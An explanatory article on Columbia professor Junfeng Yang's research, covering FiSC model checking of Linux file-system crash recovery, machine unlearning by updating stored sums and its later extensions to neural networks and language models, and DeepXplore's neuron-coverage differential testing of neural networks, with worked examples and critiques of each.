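# Junfeng Yang on machine unlearning and the systematic testing of deep learning systems

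## Who Junfeng Yang is and what he has said about making AI dependable

Junfeng Yang is a professor of computer science at Columbia University. He works on the reliability and security of software and, since the mid-2010s, of artificial intelligence systems. He is best known in AI for two papers. In 2015, he and Yinzhi Cao, then a postdoctoral researcher in his group, introduced machine unlearning, a way to change a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it. In 2017, he, Kexin Pei, Cao and Suman Jana presented DeepXplore, a program that searches neural networks for errors without people having to supply the right answers. Before these papers, he spent more than a decade looking for bugs in operating systems and storage software.

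Yang earned his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2000 and his doctorate at Stanford in 2008, according to an older edition of his Columbia Engineering faculty profile, *Junfeng Yang*. He worked at Microsoft Research in Silicon Valley for a year and joined Columbia as an assistant professor in 2008. He became a full professor in 2021, according to the current edition of the profile. He co-founded NimbleDroid, a company that turned his group's research into automatic performance testing for mobile apps.

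The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference on computer security, gave the unlearning paper a Test-of-Time Award in 2025. According to Columbia University's *Four Professors Recognized with Test of Time Awards*, the paper was honored for introducing the concept of unlearning. DeepXplore won a best paper award at the 2017 Symposium on Operating Systems Principles (SOSP). Columbia's *Select Honors and Awards* lists that award and Yang's election as a 2025 Fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing. University publicity about these honors sometimes makes stronger claims than Yang does. In *Luca Carloni and Junfeng Yang Elected 2025 ACM Fellows*, Young (2026) credits him with helping to make rigorous testing "a prerequisite for deploying large-scale AI models", but offers no evidence. On his Columbia home page, Yang says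 only that DeepXplore "helped establish systematic neural-network testing" and influenced TensorFuzz, a testing tool from Google.

### Model checking and the crash states of file systems

A file system is the part of an operating system that keeps track of files and directories on a disk. Its hardest job is recovering from a crash. A machine can lose power at any moment, with some changes already on the disk and others still in memory, and after the restart a repair program (fsck on Linux) has to make the disk consistent again.

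Ordinary tests cover crashes badly, mostly because a crash can leave the disk in too many possible states. Suppose ten blocks of data are waiting in memory when the power fails. The system may write them in any order, so any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets may have reached the disk. Yang, Twohey and colleagues (2004), in *Using Model Checking to Find Serious File System Errors*, report that one cycle of crashing, rebooting and rebuilding takes a minute or more. At one minute per cycle, testing every subset for a single moment in a single run takes about seventeen hours with ten blocks and about two years with twenty.

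Model checking treats a program as a set of states connected by operations and explores those states systematically, rather than relying on tests to reach the bad ones by chance. Traditionally, someone first had to write an abstract description of the program, which for a large system could grow as big as the program itself. The Stanford group's tool, FiSC (File System Checker), avoided this by running the actual Linux kernel inside the checker.

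FiSC starts from an empty, formatted disk and tries each available operation in turn: creating a file, renaming a directory, shortening a file, unmounting the disk. Each attempt begins from a saved copy of the state, so nothing has to reboot. FiSC compares the outcome with a simple record of which files and directories should exist, and reports a bug if the two differ. If the outcome is correct and new, FiSC adds it to a queue of states from which the search continues.

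FiSC also intercepts the disk writes and uses different combinations of the pending ones to assemble disk images that a crash could have left behind. It runs fsck on each image and checks that the repaired file system matches the state that should have survived. Because a second power cut during recovery is not all that rare, FiSC interrupts fsck partway through and restarts it. The team found no bugs in recovery from an interrupted repair as long as they kept fsck's writes in their original order, but they found such bugs in all three file systems they checked once they let the order vary.

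The number of states still grows very quickly, and much of the engineering went into limiting it. The team used tiny disks with two to four files and directories. They ignored file names, so that a directory holding "a", "b" and "c" counted as the same state as one holding "1", "2" and "3". They stored the result of every fsck run for reuse, which cut the time for one file system, ReiserFS, from about eight hours to fifteen minutes. They also replaced decisions the kernel made by the clock, such as when to write out its log, with explicit choices, so that FiSC could try both branches. FiSC could also trigger rare events, such as a failed memory allocation, whenever the search called for them.

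Yang and colleagues found 32 serious bugs, ten of which could permanently destroy data that was supposed to be safe. One of the ten, in the widely used file system ext3, shows what tests can miss. Ext3 keeps a journal, a log on the disk of changes it is about to make. After a crash, a repair program called fsck replays the journal and then clears it. The replayed changes must reach the disk before the cleared journal does, and the code contained a command to enforce that order. But when developers moved the recovery code out of the kernel into a separate program, they defined the command to do nothing. A second crash at the wrong moment could therefore leave half-repaired files and no journal entries to finish the repair. An ordinary test would trigger this bug only if it crashed the machine, crashed it again within a short window during the repair, and the writes happened to reach the disk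 in the wrong order. Two other file systems, ReiserFS and JFS, had the same kind of mistake.

Yang's home page lists all 32 bugs under ext3, JFS and ReiserFS. The paper's table lists 28 under those three, two under ext2, an older relative of ext3, and two under code that all Linux file systems share. The team found 21 bugs in JFS, partly because its developers answered quickly, which let the team patch each bug and continue checking. The counts are therefore a poor guide to which file system was the worst.

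If a model checker visits every possible state, the result amounts to a proof. FiSC never got near that. It ran out of memory after reaching 10,800 states of ext3, and had tried every operation from only 2,419 of them. It never handled more than fifteen files and directories, and never ran two operations at once. "We are far from verification," the team wrote. FiSC searched much more thoroughly than testing does but could not guarantee correctness, and the same is true of DeepXplore.

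The approach also worked on other systems. On an older version of his home page, Yang reports that a successor, eXplode, checked 17 storage systems and found serious data-loss errors in every one. At Microsoft, he extended the approach to programs that run across many machines.

### Terms from machine learning and testing

FiSC checked code that people had written by hand, whereas a machine learning system gets its behavior from examples, called training data. For a spam filter, these might be thousands of e-mails, each labeled as spam or not spam. Features are the properties of an e-mail that the filter takes into account, such as how many links it has or whether it contains the word "prize". A learning algorithm works out how the features relate to the labels and stores the result as a set of numbers, called the model. To judge a new e-mail, the filter extracts its features and feeds them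 to the model, which returns a prediction.

In this process, every training e-mail can affect the choice of features, the model's numbers and later predictions. Cao and Yang call everything a system has derived from a piece of data its lineage. Deleting the e-mail leaves its lineage in place. In the 2016 press release *New 'machine unlearning' technique wipes out unwanted data quickly and completely*, Lehigh University, Cao's later employer, gives the example of Google Search, which could mostly delete a user's raw data but not what it had computed from them.

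A neural network is a model assembled from many small units, or neurons, usually in layers. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is to pass on positive totals and replace negative ones with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. In a network that steers a car, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer produces a steering angle. There may be millions of weights or far more, and nobody chooses them by hand.

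Training sets a network's weights using a gradient, which is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number. Each slope measures how fast a result changes as that number rises. If raising a weight by 0.01 lowers the network's error by 0.002, the slope is −0.2, and training raises that weight slightly. The algorithm adjusts all the weights at once and repeats this many times. A tester can instead hold the weights fixed and calculate the slopes for the input. These slopes show which pixels to lighten or darken to change the network's answer, and DeepXplore uses them to search for inputs that cause errors.

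Code coverage, a measure from conventional software testing, is the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. If a program has 200 statements and the tests run 150 of them, coverage is 75 percent, and the tests can't expose a bug in the other 50. A program with full coverage can still be incorrect. *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems*, a 2017 blog post from Foretellix, a company that makes verification tools, gives the example of a communications module whose programmer forgot to write the part that transmits. Tests can run every line of that module without revealing the omission.

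Code coverage is close to useless for testing a neural network. The computer runs the same instructions for multiplying and adding on nearly every image, so one test may cover almost all of the code. The neurons that respond differ from image to image, depending on the network's weights.

### Public statements

Yang has published few general opinions, and several of the views that people attribute to him come from joint papers. In the earliest of these, from 2015, he and Cao proposed that designers build systems able to forget data together with its lineage. They expected "easy adoption" because both sides would gain. They reasoned that users who can withdraw their data will share more of it, and that companies will get more data and face fewer legal risks. They also imagined markets in which people could rent out the use of their data and later end the arrangement cleanly. This is a guess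 about incentives. A company has much less reason to offer forgetting if each request means retraining the model, so the technical part of the paper is about making forgetting cheap. Lehigh University's press release quotes these predictions from the introduction, which Yang and Cao wrote together. Its other direct quotation, the demand that future operations run "as if the data never existed", is from Cao alone.

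Yang also made his frankest remarks on testing jointly with his coauthors. In 2017, the writer of the Foretellix post sent his objections to the four DeepXplore authors and published their replies. They agreed that covering every neuron "will not provide any guarantees about all possible bugs", just as full code coverage does not. They also agreed that a real self-driving car would have other software around its network to catch bad decisions, and that this software needs testing too.

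In 2018, Yang told Columbia Engineering Magazine's *Machine Learning 2.0* that software now relied on machine learning for many critical decisions and that "the traditional tools are no longer adequate to the challenge." The same year, Scientific American's *When AI Steers Us Astray* paraphrased his explanation that developers often do not know how a network reaches its decisions, so they struggle to find out what went wrong when it makes a mistake. Both articles describe DeepXplore as reverse engineering a network's learning process, which is misleading because DeepXplore takes an already trained network and computes inputs that expose errors in it.

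In a 2024 interview about Raidar, his group's detector of machine-written text, Yang said that separating such text from human writing is "very important" (*A new test could help weed out AI-generated text*, Science News Explores). He added that anyone could use the idea behind Raidar, which is to ask a chatbot to rewrite a passage and see how little the chatbot changes.

His fullest general statement is the abstract of "Towards Trustworthy AI Systems", a ten-minute talk scheduled for October 13, 2025 in Seoul. The abstract appears in SOSP's *Workshop Introduction*. In it, Yang criticizes the practice of evaluating AI models by their overall accuracy on a test set, because that figure hides failures on rare inputs. (A model that is right 99 percent of the time might make its errors at random, or might make all of them on one kind of night-time scene.) He argues that "we must treat AI systems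 with the same rigor as traditional software", with tools for testing, verification, repair, monitoring and adaptation over the whole life of a system.

The comparison with software may have limits. FiSC could detect a bug because it had a record of what the disk should contain after a crash. An unlabeled photograph comes with no such record, and the DeepXplore team had told Foretellix that this lack of labels was the major problem in testing a network on its own. Yang acknowledges some of this difficulty in his abstract, writing that the tools "must be fundamentally reimagined" because a model's logic sits in millions of opaque parameters and not in explicit code.

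On his current home page, Yang describes the aim more modestly, as creating "principled, practical techniques" that make AI and software more reliable and secure. He seems to have made no public statement, in an open letter or elsewhere, on catastrophic AI risk, regulation or a pause in AI development.

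## Removing training data from a model by updating sums

The obvious way to make a spam filter forget an e-mail is to delete it from the training data and retrain from scratch, but this can take a day or more for a large system. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang coined the term machine unlearning and found a faster method for algorithms that learn only from sums computed over the training data.

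They gave three reasons why a system might need to forget. The first is privacy. Earlier researchers had inferred patients' genetic markers, with up to 75% accuracy, from a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin and some basic facts about each patient. The second is security, because an attacker who has planted crafted samples in the training data (data pollution) keeps benefiting until the system forgets them. The third is usability. A member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the TV show "Jeopardy!". The owner then kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after he deleted the search.

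They judged unlearning by its completeness and timeliness. Completeness is the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained one make the same prediction, even if that prediction is wrong, as when both classify a virus as harmless. Timeliness is how many times faster unlearning is than retraining.

### Subtracting a sample

The method comes from statistical query learning, a branch of theory in which an algorithm never sees individual samples and may only ask for statistics about all of them. For each statistic, a function gₖ turns a sample x and its label into a number, and the system adds up the results over all N samples:

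Gₖ = gₖ(x₁, label₁) + gₖ(x₂, label₂) + … + gₖ(x_N, label_N)

The learning algorithm computes the model from m such sums and nothing else:

model = Learn(G₁, G₂, …, Gₘ)

The system stores the sums along with the model. To forget sample p, it subtracts that sample's term from each sum and runs the last step again:

new model = Learn(G₁ − g₁(x_p, label_p), …, Gₘ − gₘ(x_p, label_p))

Each reduced sum is the total over all samples except p. Retraining without p would compute the same totals and apply the same final step, so it would produce an identical model. Unlearning needs only m subtractions, however large the training set is.

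The argument works only if all the functions gₖ are fixed before training starts. If the choice of g₂ depended on the value of G₁, removing a sample could change G₁ and therefore g₂, and the system would not have stored the sum for the new g₂.

Naive Bayes, a simple method for classifying e-mails or programs, meets this condition because it needs only counts. A count is a sum in which gₖ is 1 for the samples that qualify and 0 for the rest. Suppose the training data are 10 programs, of which 4 are malicious. Five programs have some feature F, and 3 of those are malicious. The probability that a program with F is malicious is then

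P(malicious | F) = P(F | malicious) × P(malicious) / P(F) = (3/4 × 4/10) / (5/10) = 3/5

To forget one malicious program with F, the system lowers four counts by one. That leaves 9 programs, 3 of them malicious, and 4 programs with F, 2 of them malicious:

P(malicious | F) = (2/3 × 3/9) / (4/9) = 2/4

Counting the nine remaining programs directly gives the same answer. (The paper has a slip here. Its formula for the new P(malicious) divides by the old total of 10, which would give 0.45.)

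Other researchers had already worked out how to add or remove samples for particular algorithms, and a group led by Chu had put standard algorithms into summation form to spread the work over many computers. Cao and Yang combined these ideas into a general method for removing training data.

### Algorithms that learn in rounds

Many algorithms compute sums that depend on earlier results. K-means, which sorts data points into k clusters, starts from k randomly chosen centers. It assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until the centers stop moving. Each average is a sum divided by a count, and the points included in the sum depend on where the centers were in the previous round. Support vector machines, which learn a boundary around or between groups of samples, also work in rounds, as does gradient descent, the step-by-step method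 that trains neural networks.

For these algorithms, Cao and Yang subtract the forgotten sample's contribution from the latest sums and resume training from there. One sample usually makes little difference, so a few more rounds should be enough.

It is less clear that the result matches retraining. It does if the algorithm can end in only one state, as a support vector machine does. K-means can end in several, depending on where it starts. Cao and Yang argue that retraining could, by chance, have started from the same centers at which unlearning resumed, and would then have reached the same result. They therefore count unlearning as complete if its result matches that of some possible retraining run. They concede that the argument fails if the algorithm could never have chosen those starting centers.

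For a neural network, this condition is very weak. Training usually starts from random weights. If these come from a normal distribution, any combination is possible, including the weights of the finished network. Suppose that a network has memorized a patient's record and fits all its training data almost perfectly. Its error on every record is close to zero, so if one record is deleted and training resumes, it stops at once. The network is unchanged and still contains the record. It meets the condition anyway, because retraining could happen to start from exactly these weights, although with millions of weights that will never happen in practice. If the random weights instead come from a narrow range that excludes some of the trained values, the same unchanged network fails the condition. The result therefore depends on how the programmer chose the starting weights, even though that choice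 has no bearing on whether the record is gone.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) closed this gap with a stricter definition in *Machine Unlearning*. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce different models. Their definition requires unlearning to produce each possible model with the same probability as training from scratch without the deleted data. The unchanged network does not meet this definition, because training from scratch without that data would almost never produce it.

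### Tests on four systems

Cao and Yang tested their method on four existing systems, none of which used a neural network. The most striking results came from Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript that uses naive Bayes. Its code was not public, so they used an independent reimplementation. They took harmless scripts from the 10,000 most popular websites and 142,350 malicious ones from Huawei. They set aside a tenth for testing.

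Zozzle detected 93.1% of the malicious scripts. Cao and Yang then polluted the training data with malicious samples carrying five extra features that no harmless script had. These samples made up 10% of the training set. The new features looked like strong signs of malice, so Zozzle gave less weight to the real ones, and its detection rate fell to 37.8%.

Zozzle also uses the training data to choose its features, so unlearning had to revise that choice. Each feature's score depends on how many malicious and how many harmless samples have it, and how many of each don't. Cao and Yang subtracted the polluted samples from these four counts, selected the features again and recomputed the probabilities. Detection returned to 93.1%, and the features and probabilities matched those from clean data. The change took 21 lines of code.

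Unlearning one sample took 0.987 seconds, about 95,000 times faster than retraining, which took 26 hours. But unlearning time grows with the number of samples, and this attack involved roughly 13,000. At about a second each, removing them all would take around three and a half hours, about seven times faster than retraining. Cao and Yang found that retraining is faster when more than 63% of the data must be removed.

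Their results for the other three systems were more mixed:

| System | Task | How it forgets | Agreement | Time to unlearn | Time to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LensKit | Recommending movies | Updated sums | 100% | 45 s | 4 min 56 s |
| Spam filter | Filtering Facebook posts | Opposite-label samples | 99.4% | 21.5 ms | 30 min |
| PJScan | Detecting malicious PDF files | Updated sums and resumed training | 100% | 156 ms | 157 ms |

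They did not convert the spam filter's decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions learned from the data, into sums. Instead, they fed the polluted posts in again with the opposite labels to cancel their effect. Polluting 1.75% of the data had cut detection from 99.1% to 17.6%, and this repair brought it back to 98.5%. The repair is good enough for security, but it would be a strange way to protect privacy, since the system would process the unwanted post a second time instead of removing it.

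Unlearning was no faster than retraining for PJScan because there were only 65 files, and starting and stopping the program took most of the time. But unlearning needed an average of 2.4 rounds, compared with 42 for retraining, so it might be faster on larger collections.

### Finding the polluted data

All this requires knowing which samples to remove. A user can point to her own data, but polluted samples may be hidden among hundreds of thousands of others. DeepXplore offered one way to find them, and *Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning* (Cao, Yu and colleagues, 2018), which Yang co-wrote, offered another.

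Their program, KARMA, starts from mistakes that users have reported and an administrator has confirmed. It looks for training samples that resemble the misclassified ones, removes a cluster of them, and checks whether the model now makes fewer mistakes. If so, it enlarges the cluster until accuracy stops improving. It then moves on to other samples until it has covered the whole training set. Machine unlearning makes this practical, because KARMA would otherwise have to retrain the model after every trial removal.

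The team tested KARMA on an e-mail spam filter with 95 polluted versions of a training set of about 466,000 messages. In the median case it found 99.2% of the polluted messages, and accuracy returned to within one percentage point of the original. The median run took 6.21 times as long as training the model.

KARMA also wrongly flagged a median of 9.2% of clean messages. If 1% of the messages are polluted, that means roughly 42,000 false alarms for 4,600 correct hits. Cao and colleagues estimate that an administrator has to check only 3% of the data at this level of pollution, but they leave out the false alarms. Including them raises the figure to about 12%. Removing everything KARMA flags would avoid the checking but lose many good samples.

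Other researchers have since studied the repair of damaged models as a problem in its own right. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) examines what developers can do after discovering that some of their training data were manipulated or wrong.

### Neural networks

The stored sums are of little use for a deep neural network. Each adjustment of the weights depends on all the earlier ones, so removing one sample near the start changes all the later adjustments. According to Bourtoule and colleagues, the error from Cao and Yang's approach grows without limit unless training is very short.

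Bourtoule and colleagues instead limit how far each sample's influence can spread. They divide the training data into separate shards, train one network on each, and combine the networks' predictions by vote. To forget a sample, they retrain only the network that was trained on it. They also split each shard into slices and save the network's weights before adding each slice, so retraining can start from the weights saved before the slice that contained the deleted sample. The result is exact because none of the remaining networks was trained on the sample.

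The speedup shrinks quickly as deletion requests add up. With 20 shards, eight random requests affect about seven of the networks. The method handled eight requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a simple task, predicting from shopping records, and 18 requests 2.45 times faster on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, the speedup for 39 requests was 1.36, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points because each network was trained on too few examples of each kind of object. Starting from networks already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points.

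Certified removal relaxes the requirement of an exact match. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give a common definition. For every set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. One early method corrects the weights in a single step and adds random noise to hide what remains of the deleted sample. It suits simple models such as linear regression. Newer methods extend such guarantees to neural networks, but under assumptions of their own.

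Approximate unlearning in the looser sense adjusts the weights without any such guarantee, and developers then check whether the result resembles a retrained model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that this resemblance is weak evidence of unlearning. A neural network learns from small batches of samples, averaging the adjustments within each batch, and two different batches can produce almost the same average. A company could therefore leave its model unchanged and present a plausible training history by replacing every batch that contained a deleted record with a matching batch that didn't. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can show only that it ran a suitable procedure, and that outsiders must be able to audit that procedure.

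*The Measure of Deception* (2025) partly answers this worry by showing that, under certain assumptions, the chance of drawing such a substitute at random is extremely small. But the worry is about a company that looks for substitutes on purpose, so the case for audits still holds. Cao and Yang's subtraction of fixed sums does well by this standard because the procedure itself provides the guarantee, while their test of comparing predictions does not.

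Even after perfect unlearning, someone who can compare the model before and after a deletion may be able to tell which data were deleted. Cao and Yang wrote that nobody can discover the deleted data were ever there if an unlearned system always agrees with a retrained one, but this is true only of someone who never saw the earlier version. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared a model's answers before and after a deletion, using full retraining as one way of deleting. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their test for whether a given sample had been deleted scored 0.89 on one decision tree. The usual test, which uses only the original model, scored about 0.5, so it was the deletion that exposed the sample. Publishing only the predicted label, without the model's confidence in it, prevented the attack.

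LensKit has the same weakness. An attacker who saved a copy of the system while it contained a user's rating could compare that copy with the system after unlearning and work out what was removed. Cao and Yang showed that the attacker would see no difference if the copy was from before the user added the rating.

### Language models

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can have billions of weights or more. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), exact methods such as sharding are generally impractical at this size because even partial retraining takes too much computation.

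Exact deletion is possible, but it can take almost as long as the original training. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, gave existing language models some further training and recorded every detail, including the order of the samples and the random numbers. To delete samples, the system goes back to a copy of the model saved before their first use and replays the training with blanks in their place. In a model with 2.8 billion weights, every weight matched a separate reference run. Deleting a random 5% of the samples took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. The replay has to start before the first deleted sample, so with m samples scattered at random it covers on average about m/(m + 1) of the training, which is half for one sample and 95% for twenty. The method also can't remove anything the model learned before the recording began.

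Most developers of unlearning methods for language models therefore settle for approximate unlearning. They typically train the model further to do worse on the unwanted text, while trying to preserve its other abilities. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested six such methods on a model with about six billion weights. One method lowered accuracy on the unwanted texts from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. After one more round of training on those texts, accuracy returned to about 77%.

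That alone doesn't prove that the knowledge survived, since any model improves on texts it trains on. Better evidence is that accuracy also recovered, though more slowly, when the team used other data, and that the model's internal representations had stayed largely intact. More aggressive unlearning sometimes caused permanent losses, but it usually damaged the model's other abilities too. The team found only one case in which a model seemed to lose the unwanted material permanently without losing much else. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise describes current methods as fragile.

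Yoon and colleagues think much of this work shouldn't be called unlearning. They would reserve the term for making a model match one retrained without a specified set of data, which is close to what Cao and Yang had in mind. Many tests instead reward a model for failing to answer questions about the unwanted material, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score, although a retrained model might answer some of them correctly from other sources. Some tests, such as TOFU, were designed to include a comparison with a retrained model, but later users have sometimes left it out. Others, such as WMDP, never had one. WMDP measures whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and hacking. Matching a retrained model may not be desirable for that purpose, because the retrained model could have picked up the same knowledge elsewhere. The knowledge needs to stay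 gone, and the relearning experiments give reason to doubt that it does.

Language models also increasingly work with search tools, stored memories and other models, all of which can hold copies of deleted data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests of the model alone cannot show that the data are gone from the whole system, or that later updates won't bring them back. Cao and Yang, who in 2015 called unlearning "only the first (albeit important) step", had planned to build systems that would track the lineage of data across all operations, possibly across the whole Web.

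## Finding errors in neural networks by comparing them

Developers usually test a neural network on labeled examples kept out of the training data. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, point to two problems with this. First, such examples are mostly ordinary, so they may never reach the parts of a network that respond to rare inputs. Suppose a network that tells cars from faces has one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. Hardly any photograph contains a red nose, so ordinary tests will probably not reveal that the network mistakes a clown for a car. Second, somebody has to supply the right answers, which is expensive and sometimes hard even for experts, who may be unable to tell whether a program is malicious without running it.

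DeepXplore uses neuron coverage to reach rare inputs and differential testing to make up for missing labels. Differential testing gives the same input to several systems built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign of error. Programmers had already used it on compilers and other ordinary software. If two driving networks steer right and a third steers left on the same road, at least one is probably wrong, and testers can detect this without labeling the image.

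### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates, meaning that the neuron's output rises above a threshold t. For a set of tests T,

coverage = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (total number of neurons)

The paper's formula has "for all x" instead of "for at least one x". This must be a mistake, because with "for all", a neuron would count as covered only if every test activated it, so adding tests could never raise coverage. The paper's text gives the right condition.

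In the paper's example, a picture of a red car activates 5 of a small network's 8 neurons, so coverage is 5/8 = 0.625. If a second picture activates two of the remaining three, coverage rises to 7/8, regardless of which of the first five it also activates.

Pei and colleagues offer some evidence that neuron coverage is a useful measure. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of a network's code, but at a threshold of 0.75 they covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons, depending on the network. In a network that reads handwritten digits, each image activated roughly 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit had about 74 active neurons in common, while two images of different digits had only 46. Coverage therefore reflects, at least to some extent, how varied the inputs are, but these results don't show whether it also reflects how many errors the inputs expose.

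### The search

DeepXplore starts from a seed, an unlabeled input that all the networks put in the same class c. It picks one network, j, at random and tries to alter the input so that j changes its answer while the others keep theirs. It also picks a neuron n that no test has activated so far and tries to raise its output. A single formula combines these goals:

objective(x) = (sum of the other networks' confidence in c) − λ₁ × (j's confidence in c) + λ₂ × (output of neuron n)

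The number λ₁ sets how strongly the search pushes j away from its original answer, and λ₂ sets how much weight coverage gets. DeepXplore computes the slope of the objective for every pixel and moves the image in the direction that raises it:

new x = x + s × gradient

Here s is the step size. Before each step, DeepXplore adjusts the gradient to keep the input realistic. For photographs, the user chooses among three rules. The first lets DeepXplore change only the lighting, and only uniformly. The second lets it alter one small rectangle, as if something blocked part of the lens, and the third lets it add tiny black patches that imitate dirt. For Android apps, DeepXplore may only add entries to the manifest, a file that lists an app's components and permissions, so that the app keeps working.

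Suppose an image has just two pixels, and networks A, B and C all classify it as a car. DeepXplore picks C, with λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.1 and an activation threshold of 0.25. The slopes in this made-up example show how much each value changes when a pixel gets one unit brighter:

| | Now | Slope, left pixel | Slope, right pixel | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's confidence in "car" | 0.90 | −0.001 | +0.001 | 0.90 |
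| B's confidence in "car" | 0.85 | −0.001 | 0 | 0.86 |
| C's confidence in "car" | 0.80 | +0.004 | +0.003 | 0.73 |
| Output of the inactive neuron | 0.20 | −0.010 | −0.020 | 0.50 |

The slopes of the objective are

left pixel: −0.001 − 0.001 − 0.004 + 0.1 × (−0.010) = −0.007

right pixel: 0.001 + 0 − 0.003 + 0.1 × (−0.020) = −0.004

Both are negative, so darkening the image raises the objective. The lighting rule requires the same change to every pixel, so with a step size of 10, DeepXplore lowers both by 10 units. C's confidence falls by 10 × (0.004 + 0.003) = 0.07, while A and B barely change. The neuron's output passes the threshold. If "car" and "face" are the only classes, C switches to "face" once its confidence drops below 0.5, which takes five steps. DeepXplore then saves the image as a test, updates its record of active neurons and moves on to the next seed.

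The coverage term can give the search no direction, because many neurons output zero whenever their total is negative. If a neuron's total is well below zero, a small change in the image leaves its output at zero, so its slope is also zero.

### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, general photographs from ImageNet, frames from driving videos, PDF files and Android apps. The smallest network had 52 neurons and the largest 94,059. Starting from 2,000 seed inputs per run, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that made a given network disagree with the others. On a laptop, each took about a second on average. In the best-known example, a driving network correctly turns left on a mountain road, but steers right into the guardrail when the image is slightly darker.

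The team counts every disagreement as an error. If an input has exactly one right answer, at least one network must be wrong. But an altered image may no longer clearly belong to any class, and two different steering angles may both be safe.

DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random test inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes computed to fool a network. Since DeepXplore searches for inputs that increase coverage, these results show that the search works, but not that coverage helps to find errors.

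The team also took three digit-recognition networks trained on 60,000 images and trained them further with 100 of the new images added. It labeled the new images by a majority vote among the networks. Accuracy was 1 to 3% higher than after adding the same number of random or adversarial images. According to the paper's abstract, retraining improves a model's accuracy by up to 3%, but that can't be the gain over the original networks, which already scored between 98.3% and 99.0% and so could gain less than two points.

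In another experiment, the team trained one digit-recognition network on clean data and another on polluted data, with 30% of the 9s labeled 1. DeepXplore generated images that the clean network classified as 9 and the polluted one as 1. The team then searched for the training images most similar to these and identified 95.6% of the mislabeled ones. But the method needed a network trained on clean data, which the victim of an attack may not have, and the team doesn't report how many correctly labeled images the method flagged.

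### Whether coverage helps to find errors

Pei and colleagues checked what the coverage term contributes by running the search on 2,000 digit images without it (λ₂ = 0) and with it (λ₂ = 1). They did this three times:

| Run | Disagreements, without and with | Neuron coverage, without and with | Diversity, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871, 776 | 69.4%, 70.6% | 237.9, 283.3 |
| 2 | 789, 680 | 66.7%, 67.8% | 194.6, 253.2 |
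| 3 | 734, 658 | 68.9%, 70.2% | 170.8, 182.7 |

The coverage term lowered the number of disagreements by 10 to 14% and raised diversity by 7 to 30%. The team considers this worthwhile because many disagreements can be slight variations on one underlying fault. But they measured diversity as the total change in pixel values between a generated image and its seed, averaged over the images. DeepXplore could only lighten or darken the images in this experiment, so higher diversity just means a larger change in brightness, which is weak evidence that the errors had more varied causes.

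Google's TensorFuzz was influenced by DeepXplore but doesn't use neuron coverage. In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) credit the DeepXplore team with introducing the measure and with using gradients to compare several networks. But they reject the measure as too easy to satisfy, citing a finding that 25 random digit images cover close to 100% of a network's neurons. (The DeepXplore paper reports much lower figures because it uses a threshold of 0.75, while the near-100% figure counts any positive output.) TensorFuzz instead records the outputs of a group of neurons together and treats an input as new if the resulting pattern is far enough from every earlier one.

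TensorFuzz also makes random changes to its inputs instead of following gradients. Odena and Goodfellow modeled it on AFL and libFuzzer, which test ordinary programs this way. One reason for using random changes is that some errors, such as a calculation that suddenly returns "not a number", give no gradient to follow. Like DeepXplore, TensorFuzz can look for disagreements between networks. Odena and Goodfellow compared a digit network with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two networks agreed on all 10,000 test images, but TensorFuzz found small changes that made them disagree for 70% of the images it tried. Random changes without the coverage measure found none. So a coverage measure can help a search, even if neuron coverage is the wrong one to use.

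Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) made the most direct challenge to neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard methods for producing adversarial examples and added a term that rewards more varied neuron activity, which raises coverage. Using eight networks and many settings, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. For each combination of network, attack method and threshold, they then calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network.

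Of the 64 results, 33 were negative and only 2 showed a strong positive correlation. Those 2 came from the same network under the same attack. Under the other attack, that network's correlations at the same thresholds were slightly negative. Higher coverage also went with less natural images in 44 of the 64 results, and only one result showed a strong correlation in the opposite direction.

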